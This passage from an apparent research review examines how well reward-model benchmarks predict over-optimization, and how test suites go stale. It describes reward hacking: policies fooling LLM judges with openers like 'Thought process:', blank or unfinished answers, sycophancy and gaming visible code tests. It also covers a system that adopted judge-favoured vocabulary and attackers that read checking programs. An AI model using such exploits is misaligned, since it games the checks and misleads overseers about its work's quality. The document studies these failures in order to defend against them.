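### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives a clearer example of two reward models that score about the same on benchmarks but have very different effects in training. Both models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, are generative, so they write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. When Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with each model, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

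The judges' written reasons suggest why. Suppose a user says that a presentation went terribly, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but only because it has a bulleted list. A benchmark would count this choice as correct, but a policy trained on it would learn to write bullets. Lai and colleagues had a stronger language model compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. Depending on the benchmark, the reasons didn't match for 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

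They then counted a choice as correct only if the reasons matched too. Across the judges they tested, this stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the average performance of the resulting policies, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Most of the contrast comes from RRM-32B. In the published figures for the other six judges, the correlations are 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Checking the reasons still seems to help, but six or seven judges, most of them versions of the same two models, are too few to say by how much. The method also works only for reward models that write reasons, and the stated reason may not be what determined the choice.

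### Benchmarks built to predict over-optimization

The most direct way to evaluate a reward model is to train a policy on it and test the policy, but doing this for every candidate is too expensive. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a benchmark of cheaper tasks meant to predict the result. The benchmark doesn't solve the mismatch problem, though. In Malik and colleagues' comparison, the reward model that did best on the benchmark's correctness questions was the Llama-based one whose policy hardly improved.

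Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, worked backwards from over-optimization itself. They took 14 public reward models and ran best-of-n on 500 mathematics problems, with up to 1,024 responses per problem. For each reward model they fitted two of the parabolas that Gao and colleagues had introduced, one to the reward model's score, $g$, and one to the true quality, $f$. With $x$ as the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ as its largest value, the degree of over-optimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true one:

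$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

A value of zero means score and quality rise together. Measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a small test that would predict it. They tried 16 designs, which differ in where the correct and incorrect solutions come from and how many of them the reward model must compare. For two policies, the table gives $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that a design's scores account for. Here the measure of quality is whether the final answer is correct.

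| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Mathematics policy | General policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 before alignment training (as in RewardBench) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style variants of one solution | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
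| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The RewardBench design fails because the solutions it compares look so different. The human-written ones averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, so a reward model could score well or badly just because of how it treats length. The result for style variants is more relevant to fixed suites. Tests that restyled one wrong solution predicted over-optimization poorly, while tests that added different wrong solutions predicted it well. Varied mistakes probably cover more of what a reward model has to score when it selects from a thousand responses.

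Kim and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, and the designs that best matched $\gamma$ were not the best at predicting the PPO results. One design had an $r^2$ close to 0.9 for $\gamma$ but 0.74 for PPO, while the best design for PPO exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. A simpler explanation is that $\gamma$ comes from best-of-n, so a test that fits $\gamma$ perfectly also fits whatever is peculiar to best-of-n. With 14 reward models, the difference could also be chance.

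The correlations in the table are probably somewhat too high for the best designs, because Kim and colleagues chose those designs from 16 candidates using the same data. When they tried a similar design on code and safety with nine reward models, it still did better than two existing benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. In safety, reward models with higher RM-Bench scores strongly tended to select worse responses.

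Some evidence also supports emphasizing the worst results. The review *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations are more informative about the resulting policy than average performance is, and suggests that leaderboards should look for shortcomings. Searching for exploits extends this idea.

A developer who could predict $\gamma$ perfectly would know only how badly optimization is likely to go. They wouldn't know what to fix, because $\gamma$ doesn't show whether the policy will write bullet points, flattery or a single empty sentence.

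### Exploits that search finds and ordinary policies do not

Most exploits that researchers have seen in ordinary training exaggerate things language models already do. Policies write more lists and longer answers, agree with the user too readily, or tailor code to visible tests. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, after which over-optimization followed.

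The adoption formula fits this pattern because it implies that common habits can take over even when the reward model overrates them only slightly. If the policies that Beigi and colleagues trained with a KL penalty were close to the optimum, the rise in code gaming implies an average advantage of only about $3\beta$, and the rise in sycophancy implies $0.8\beta$. An exploit that starts at a probability of one in a trillion would need an advantage of almost $28\beta$ to make up half of the output.

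Searches often find weaknesses quite different from those that trained policies exploit. Bukharin and colleagues' attacking policy, Adv-RM, found exploits involving missing punctuation and gibberish, while the ordinary policy they deliberately over-trained produced few serious exploits. This counts against the attack if the purpose of testing is to predict what the next training run will produce.

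On the other side, retraining the reward model on Adv-RM's finds let ordinary policies train two to three times as long before getting worse. This is an experiment and not only a correlation, so it is stronger evidence than any benchmark correlation that the finds are useful. They could be useful without being accurate predictions, in at least three ways:

- The strange exploits and the ordinary ones may share a cause. A reward model that has seen little bad text of unusual kinds may overrate a whole region of it, and a few examples from that region could lower the scores of many others, including some that lie on a policy's path.
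- Any varied bad text might help, as the results of training on responses taken from other prompts suggested.
- Retraining may simply have replaced one set of errors with another, which the next policy needed time to find.

Making reward models more robust seems to reduce ordinary exploits as well as strange ones. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Hong, Lee and colleagues found that policies trained on their more robust 8-billion-parameter reward models wrote responses 40% shorter, and excessive length is one of the most common exploits. These policies also had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark. But repeated repairs may help less each time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which retraining reward models on new human feedback slowed over-optimization, though with smaller gains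 in each round.

Current evidence supports using attacks like Adv-RM to generate training data more than it supports using them to predict which exploits a policy will learn. Searches that stay close to ordinary text, such as best-of-n or Wang and colleagues' search over described habits, are more likely to find exploits that a policy would adopt. But nobody has yet used the exploits these searches find to repair a reward model and measured how much longer it can guide training.

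### Why a rare exploit may still matter

How rare an exploit is depends on the starting model. A policy already trained on code, or on a different flawed reward, may have tendencies that another model lacks, as the spread from code gaming to sycophancy in Beigi and colleagues' experiments suggests. If such training raises an exploit's starting probability from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 10,000, the threshold at $\beta = 0.1$ drops by only 1.84 points, but the expected number of times the exploit appears in a run of 800,000 responses rises from nearly zero to about 80.

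Developers also use reward models for years and with many policies. A longer run takes more samples, a smaller $\beta$ lowers the threshold, and an optimizer that explores more widely can find paths that ordinary training misses. Some optimizers don't need a gradual path, because adding a single sentence to a system's instructions can make an almost nonexistent behavior the usual one. Wahi describes a system that revised its own written instructions to score better with a language-model judge. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, which raised the pass rate on one criterion from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving the system's precision at identifying defects.

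This is a good reason to record rare exploits and retest for them whenever the starting model or training method changes, but not to treat them all as urgent. A reward model can score any possible text, so it will overrate an enormous number of texts, and developers can repair only a few of these errors. The estimates of $p$ and $\Delta$ give a reasonable order of priority, with a habit that the current model shows in 1% of responses well ahead of a string that no model would write.

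### An experiment that would decide between the methods

None of the studies described so far measured how well each method predicts the exploits that appear in later training. Tiwari and colleagues' test of Qwen-7B comes closest, but it covers only one exploit in one reward model, which is too little evidence to judge any method.

A decisive experiment would begin with several frozen reward models. Separate teams would test each of them with a fixed suite, best-of-n, a search for described habits and an attacking policy, all with the same compute and working hours. Before any training, each team would submit a list of the exploits it expects. For each exploit, the team would estimate $p$ and $\Delta$ and provide a program or written rule for recognizing it, so that nobody could later count a vague prediction as a success.

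Other researchers would then train ordinary policies on the reward models, varying the starting model, algorithm, random seed and $\beta$, and continue each run well past its best checkpoint. People who hadn't seen the predictions would read samples from each stage and list every habit that became more common, raised the reward and made responses worse. Average quality alone could miss these habits. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies trained on visual rewards, found that the task success rate could rise while one kind of failure became more common.

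Let $P$ be the set of exploits that a method predicted and $O$ the set that training produced. Each observed exploit $e$ has a harm $h_e$, equal to the rise in its frequency times the quality it costs. Two numbers then summarize the method:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap O|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{harm predicted} = \frac{\sum_{e \in P \cap O} h_e}{\sum_{e \in O} h_e}$$

Weighting exploits by harm can reverse the comparison. Suppose training produces four exploits, which account for 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the total harm. A fixed suite predicts ten exploits, including the two least harmful of these four. An attacking policy predicts two, including the most harmful of the four. The suite predicts half of the four exploits but only 20% of the harm, while the attack predicts a quarter of them and 50% of the harm. The attack also has higher precision, at 50% compared with the suite's 20%.

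The comparison needs a control, because "answers will get longer" is a safe prediction for almost any reward model. The control should be one general list of common exploits, written by someone who has never seen the reward models. We can conclude that a method reveals something about a particular reward model only if it predicts exploits better than this list. The varied training conditions would also test the argument about rare exploits. If exploits with tiny estimated probabilities appear when training uses other starting models or weaker penalties, developers should repair them early.

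A second stage would explain why retraining on exploits helps. For each method, researchers would retrain the reward model on the exploits that method found, then use it to train new policies. For comparison, they would also retrain one reward model on an equal number of unrelated bad responses and another on the original data with a new random seed. If all three reward models guide training equally well, the particular exploits made no difference. If only the first improves training, and the exploits that disappear are ones the method had listed, then the method predicted those exploits and retraining on them prevented them.

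The first stage would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. Five reward models, three starting models and two random seeds make 30 training runs. Bukharin and colleagues needed 192 A100 hours per policy, and these runs would be three times as long to go past the peak, so training would take about 17,000 A100 hours. The searches and the human reading would be additional. Each additional algorithm or value of $\beta$ would add about another 17,000 hours.

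## Whether fixed suites go stale once reward models are trained against them

Once a fixed suite has exposed a weakness, developers usually train the next reward model to avoid it, and the score goes up. Sometimes the higher score reflects a better reward model, but sometimes the suite has gone stale and its score now shows little about how the reward model will behave in training. A suite can go stale in four ways.

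| Problem | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Test items, or close copies of them, end up in the training data | The score is higher on the published items than on new items written in the same way |
| Saturation | Almost every serious candidate passes | Reward models with equal scores produce policies of different quality |
| Overshoot | A repair for one bias creates the opposite bias | The repaired model does worse than before on a mirrored test |
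| Policy drift | Policies move to behavior that no test item resembles | The score on stored text holds steady while errors rise on the policy's newest responses |

A high score is compatible with all four, and also with a successful repair.

### Leaked items and saturated scores

Leakage can raise scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter language model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks after training on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when trained instead on 15,000 ordinary examples.

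*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some public base models can write out complete test questions, with options and answers, that are not in their input. It proposes recalculating each score with every leaked item marked wrong. If a model passes 180 of 200 items and 30 of those passes are on leaked items, its score drops from 90% to 75%. This method is harsh for a suite of paired responses, where guessing alone would get half of the leaked items right.

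A suspected leak of RewardBench prompts into reward-model training data turned out to be harmless. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that about 5,000 of its training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. After the developers removed the affected pairs and retrained two reward models, overall scores didn't fall, and scores on safety and reasoning rose. A prompt probably doesn't help a model much on a test without the two responses and their label.

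Suites built on metamorphic relations are partly protected from going stale, because a developer who trains on paraphrases can still test fairly on paraphrases of new responses. But the paraphrase test then no longer gives evidence about other weaknesses. Wu and colleagues had to test other kinds of edit separately to find out that the benefits of their paraphrase training carried over to them.

Saturation is harder to interpret, because a reward model also scores perfectly when developers have really fixed the flaw. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that most of the useful signal in an old benchmark comes from the few items that are still difficult and haven't leaked. Small tests also saturate before the flaw is gone. If a reward model passes all 70 items in a category, its true failure rate on such items could still be about 4%. The category is still worth running, though, because a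 new reward model that fails items its predecessors all passed has a fault worth investigating.

### A length bias that changed direction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, provide the clearest case of overshoot. They tested five reward models on problems from GSM8K. For each problem, a small language model supplied a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect solution of similar length (184 words) and a padded version of the correct solution (477 words). Fein and colleagues then compared two success rates:

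$$\text{gap} = P\big[r(\text{verbose correct}) > r(\text{incorrect})\big] - P\big[r(\text{concise correct}) > r(\text{incorrect})\big]$$

The gap should be zero, because padding a correct solution shouldn't affect whether it beats a wrong one. The gap is positive if the reward model favors length and negative if it penalizes length.

An older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, had a positive gap. It did no better than chance when the solutions were of ordinary length, but it usually chose the correct solution when that solution was padded. Several newer models had a negative gap, so padding the correct solution made them more likely to prefer a wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias.

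The experiment doesn't compare one reward model before and after the curation, and the newer models differ from the old one in other ways too. The language model that padded the solutions may also have introduced some mistakes, in which case part of the penalty was justified.

Even the direction of the length bias depends on the test. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is one of the models that overshot, yet its scores still rise with length on the varied responses in RewardBench 2 (a rank correlation of 0.27), possibly because longer responses there are better on average. A developer who watched only this correlation would keep trying to reduce it and make the overshoot worse.

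*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) provides the missing comparison of one reward model before and after a correction. It uses RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses. The more elaborate style belongs to the better response in Easy pairs and to the worse response in Hard pairs. The table shows the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX under three corrections that require no retraining.

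| Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty for each character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimate the effect of length and subtract it | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Hold selected neurons at typical values | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the estimated effect of length replaced one bias with its opposite and left overall accuracy unchanged. A suite of only Hard pairs would have shown this as a 30-point gain. The last method, Shinoda and colleagues' own, avoids the reversal on this reward model mainly because it changes very little. On a second, smaller reward model, it raised Hard accuracy by about two points and lowered Easy accuracy by half a point.

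### Biases that remain

Fein and colleagues found that other well-known biases also persist. A good reward model should prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged correct one, and either of those to a wrong answer. But when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five reward models also preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, so a policy could exploit them by never expressing doubt.

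To remove a bias, Fein and colleagues look for a direction in the reward model's internal state $h$ that corresponds to it. They average the states for responses with the feature, subtract the average for responses without it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, and they then remove that part of each new state:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the edited state has no component along $p$. This edit works fairly well for length and hedging, and it lowers accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one percentage point. When the edited models chose the best of 64 solutions to GSM8K problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

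The right strength for removing the confidence directions depends on the reward model, however. In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether it could pick out the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model built on Qwen3, but reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based leaderboard leader. At $\alpha = 1.5$, it was close to zero for both. In some models, the preference for confident labels apparently contains real information, which the edit also removes.

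Repairing one direction at a time works only if the bias has its own direction, and the method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model could answer correctly by itself, then added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still favored it 24% to 63% of the time. The edit couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

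### The life of one exploit

A policy discovered the next exploit during training. The reward came from a judge, a 72-billion-parameter language model that compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, saw the policy's responses shrink to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving problems and was writing only phrases such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge kept accepting them. (Tiwari and colleagues' policy settled on almost the same sentence with a quite different kind of reward model.)

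Zhao and colleagues turned the discovery into a fixed suite of ten responses: six openers, including the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and four inputs of only punctuation or a blank space. On questions from five datasets, Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 81% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Some obvious remedies proved unreliable. Asking a 7-billion-parameter judge to reason first, and taking a majority vote over five attempts, raised its error rate on GSM8K from 13% to 88%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked much better, but some tasks can't be judged without the question.

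For a more lasting repair, they took 20,000 questions from an existing training set, had a language model begin a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers and added them to the original 160,000 examples. None of the ten test phrases appeared among them, so passing the test required more than memorizing the added sentences.

Later, Li and colleagues tested the repaired judge with the strings from their beam search. They also tested a judge trained from the same language model on only the original 160,000 examples, so comparing the two shows what the extra data added.

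| Judge, all based on Qwen2.5-7B | Average success of the ten listed phrases | Wrong answers accepted with at least one searched string |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 12.6% | 94.6% |
| 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| The same plus 20,000 fragments | 0.1% | 5.8% |

The last column averages four datasets. Its first row isn't directly comparable with the other two, because the strings in that row came from a search on the model being tested, while the strings in the other rows came from searches on other models.

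Ordinary training as a judge accounts for most of the improvement on the listed phrases. The fragments still helped with the worst case, since the highest success rate for any phrase on any dataset fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. A policy needs only one phrase that works, so this could matter more than the average. Against the searched strings, the extra data made almost no difference. By then the ten phrases could barely distinguish the two trained judges, and they gave no hint that a search would find other strings that worked on both. (The searched strings replaced the whole response. These are the two specialized judges that rejected all of them at the end of a wrong solution.)

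Li and colleagues also repaired a 30-billion-parameter judge by training it on strings from their search, then used it to train policies. Five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed with the original judge, and none did with the repaired one. The most common exploit with the original judge was an empty response, which the policy had found for itself. Across these runs and a second set on GSM8K, the original judge accepted 11,594 empty responses and the repaired judge accepted 74. The repair therefore protected against more than the exact strings in the judge's training data, at least for this very small policy.

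### RewardHackBench and HARVE

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces both a test suite and a repair, so it is a good place to check whether the repair works beyond that suite. The suite, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs in 13 categories. For 784 of the pairs, two lawyers wrote or revised questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. A language model then rewrote each answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs came from RewardBench, so a newer reward model may already have been trained on similar pairs.

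Eight reward models chose the good answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but accuracy varied widely by category. One category of faulty reasoning was saturated, with six of the eight models making no mistakes. When the bad answer differed by leaving out necessary caveats, one model was right only 21% of the time.

The repair, HARVE, changes only the last step of the reward model, which calculates the score as $r = w \cdot h$ for a fixed list of weights $w$. Liu and colleagues take training pairs that fool the reward model and average the difference between the internal states of the bad and good answers. They do this for three or four of the model's weakest categories. If $P$ projects onto the resulting directions, the new weights are

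$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

This is mathematically the same operation that Fein and colleagues use, since $w \cdot (h - \alpha P h) = (w - \alpha P w) \cdot h$. The methods differ mainly in how they find the directions.

The test uses different items from the repair but includes the same categories. Liu and colleagues used 20% of the legal and policy pairs to find the directions, 10% to help choose $\alpha$, and 70% for the final test. They report the largest gains in the categories they repaired. The remaining categories are a better guide to whether the repair generalizes. The table averages the paper's results over the eight reward models.

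| Method | Gain in repaired categories | Gain in other categories |
|---|---|---|
| HARVE | 24.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Further training on general preferences plus some of the same pairs | 7.3 points | 2.2 points |

In the paper's text, the gain in the repaired categories is smaller, at 21.1 points. HARVE is far better than ordinary training on the weaknesses it targets, but ordinary training helped more in the other categories. According to the text, HARVE improved those other categories for all eight reward models, but in the published table three of the models got slightly worse.

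The choice of $\alpha$ is a further concern. After the edit, the weight along a repaired direction $v$ is $(1-\alpha)(w \cdot v)$. At $\alpha = 1$ the direction no longer affects the reward, and above 1 its effect reverses. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, so all eight edited models now penalize what they used to reward along these directions. This may be useful if a direction contains only the flaw, but these directions overlap considerably with one for polished, elaborate style, which good answers can also have.

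The paper's outside test uses only the Hard part of RM-Bench, so it can't show whether the bias was removed or reversed. As the length corrections showed, a reward model can gain 30 points on that part by acquiring the opposite bias. Results for the Easy part would help to tell which happened.

Liu and colleagues did not train policies on the edited models, but a follow-up with the same lead author, *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), does so for one reward model. The method stores a separate edit for each of several known biases and chooses among them for each new dataset. Policies trained on the edited rewards were less wordy and less sycophantic, and a language-model judge rated their quality as similar. Someone still has to list the possible biases in advance, so the method has no edit for an exploit that nobody has described.

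### When the policy moves

Li and colleagues observed policy drift with a judge called General-Verifier. It looked like the most robust of the ten judges they tested, as their searched strings fooled it on no more than 4% of questions in any dataset. But when they used it as the reward, all five training runs collapsed. None of the searched strings resembled an unfinished solution, but the policies learned to write solutions that stopped before giving an answer, and the judge filled in its own answer and approved it.

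A different fixed suite might have given some warning. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted a single blank space as a correct answer to 67% of problems in one mathematics dataset. Li and colleagues had almost no success with the same ten phrases that Zhao's team used, so the two teams must have set up the judge differently. Even with a fixed list of phrases, results can depend on details such as the wording of the judge's prompt.

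Drift can also be gradual. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses. In one study it describes, a judge without access to a reference answer correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak language models, but the same judge rejected only 17% of those from the strongest. Its error rate on the weak models' answers was therefore a poor guide to its error rate on the strongest models' answers. In another study, a policy was trained on a weak judge's grades of medical answers, and the undeserved share of the criteria for which it newly earned credit rose from 39% to 65%.

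Errors don't always grow, and there was no such trend under a stronger medical judge. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study of faulty programming tests in which the number of wrong programs that passed didn't increase over 800 training steps. They consider it plausible that fixed tests understate how often a policy will produce exploits, but note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning. To measure it, a tester would have to freeze the reward model, collect the policy's responses at regular intervals, and have people or a program grade them. Tiwari and colleagues' rephrasing test is a small step toward such a measurement.

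### Old suites keep some value, and searches go stale too

The strongest evidence that old tests can remain useful comes from image recognition. Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark researchers had used for years, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model scored lower on the new images, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They attributed the lower scores mainly to slightly harder images rather than overfitting to the old test.

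The comparison with reward models is imperfect because image researchers, who compared their models on one test for years, didn't normally design fixes for the categories a model failed. Someone could run the same experiment on a reward-model suite by writing new items from the original instructions, then testing old and new reward models on both sets. If only the models trained on the suite's categories scored lower on the new items, that would be good evidence that the suite had gone stale. Lambert describes a version for mathematics benchmarks that takes less work, in which researchers slightly alter the original questions to see which models had adapted to the old format.

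A search also becomes less informative when developers train against its results and repeat it. Adv-RM stopped finding exploits after two rounds, although that result covered only one kind of attacker. A repeated search can stop working before the weakness is gone. When Li and colleagues repeated their search on two repaired judges, it produced no working strings, but strings from new searches on other language models still fooled one of those judges on 12% of questions.

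The gains from repeatedly retraining a reward model also shrink. In iterated RLHF, developers collect preferences about the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them and train another policy, so each policy acts as a search that supplies the next training data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In the first round, the policy's gold-model score collapsed beyond about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth, the score stayed positive at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

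Policies did best when their reward models were trained on preferences from every round rather than only the latest. Part of the benefit came from having more data, since a fixed-size sample mixed from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Wolf and colleagues found that a badly over-optimized policy was hard to correct, and that the safest option was to start each round from the original model. Their policy had only 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million, so a larger system might need a different number of rounds.

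### Ways to renew a suite

Each way of renewing a suite protects against some kinds of staleness and does little about others.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out categories | Repairs that improve only what developers targeted | Exploits outside every category | Developers can't train on some known weaknesses |
| Private items | Leakage | Overshoot and policy drift | Outsiders can't inspect the test |
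| New items from search results | Saturation and some policy drift | Anything the search can't find | Checking the new items for each reward model |
| Fresh search with a fixed budget | Weaknesses that remain after a repair | Exploits that need a different or stronger attacker | Computing and human judgment for each release |

Holding out categories is the easiest improvement, because most suites already have categories. A developer would divide them before any repair and report the gains on the repaired and held-out categories separately. HARVE's results show how different the two gains can be. Failures that share a cause must stay in the same half, even if they have different names. If "too many bullet points" is in one half and "too much bold text" is in the other, a single change to how the reward model treats formatting could affect both.

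Keeping test items private solves a narrower problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several related precautions, including hidden answers, encryption and canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text that lets developers find and delete test files in their training data, so it works only if they look for it. Hiding the answers does little to protect a reward-model suite when any competent reader can tell which response is better. Repeated submissions also reveal information about private items, because a developer can keep whichever changes raise the score.

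Search results can supply new items for a fixed suite, but testers should choose them for variety more than for strength. Li and colleagues trained the judge Omni-Judge on different selections of the strings they had found, then tested it on strings from searches on other families of language models. Before training, those strings fooled it on 30% of questions. Training on the ten most effective strings raised this to 98%, but training on ten that covered nine different kinds lowered it to 4%. They trained only once on each selection, so the exact figures may vary, but such a large difference is unlikely to be chance. A suite filled with the strongest results of one search could be similarly narrow.

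Each new item also needs a paired test for the opposite error. If a search finds that a reward model overrates long answers, one test should check that padding the worse response doesn't make it win, and another should check that a complete answer still beats a shorter one that omits something important. A repair has to pass both. Of these measures, only pairing directly detects overcorrection, and it roughly doubles the work of writing the suite.

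A fresh search must use the same budget for each release, because a developer who cut the budget could report fewer exploits without having fixed any. By the same arithmetic as for best-of-n, an attacker that fails in all of $B$ independent attempts probably has a true success rate below $3/B$. That limit is 0.3% after 1,000 failed attempts and 3% after 100, and it applies only to the attacker tested. Real searches use the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones, so their attempts aren't independent, and the formula works best when $B$ counts whole searches run with different random seeds.

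Two papers suggest giving the attacker more information than a policy would have, though they study programs that check an AI agent's work, not learned reward models. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), attackers that couldn't see the checking program missed a particular exploit in all 49 attempts, while attackers that could read it found the exploit twice. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes repeated rounds of attack and repair, after which an attacker with hints succeeded in 5.2% of trials, but a stronger attacker that could read the checking program succeeded in 63.1%. The latter figure would have been 91.2% if the attackers in the repair rounds hadn't been able to read the program. The equivalent for a reward model would be to give the search the model's weights and gradients, along with a list of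 everything the last repair targeted.
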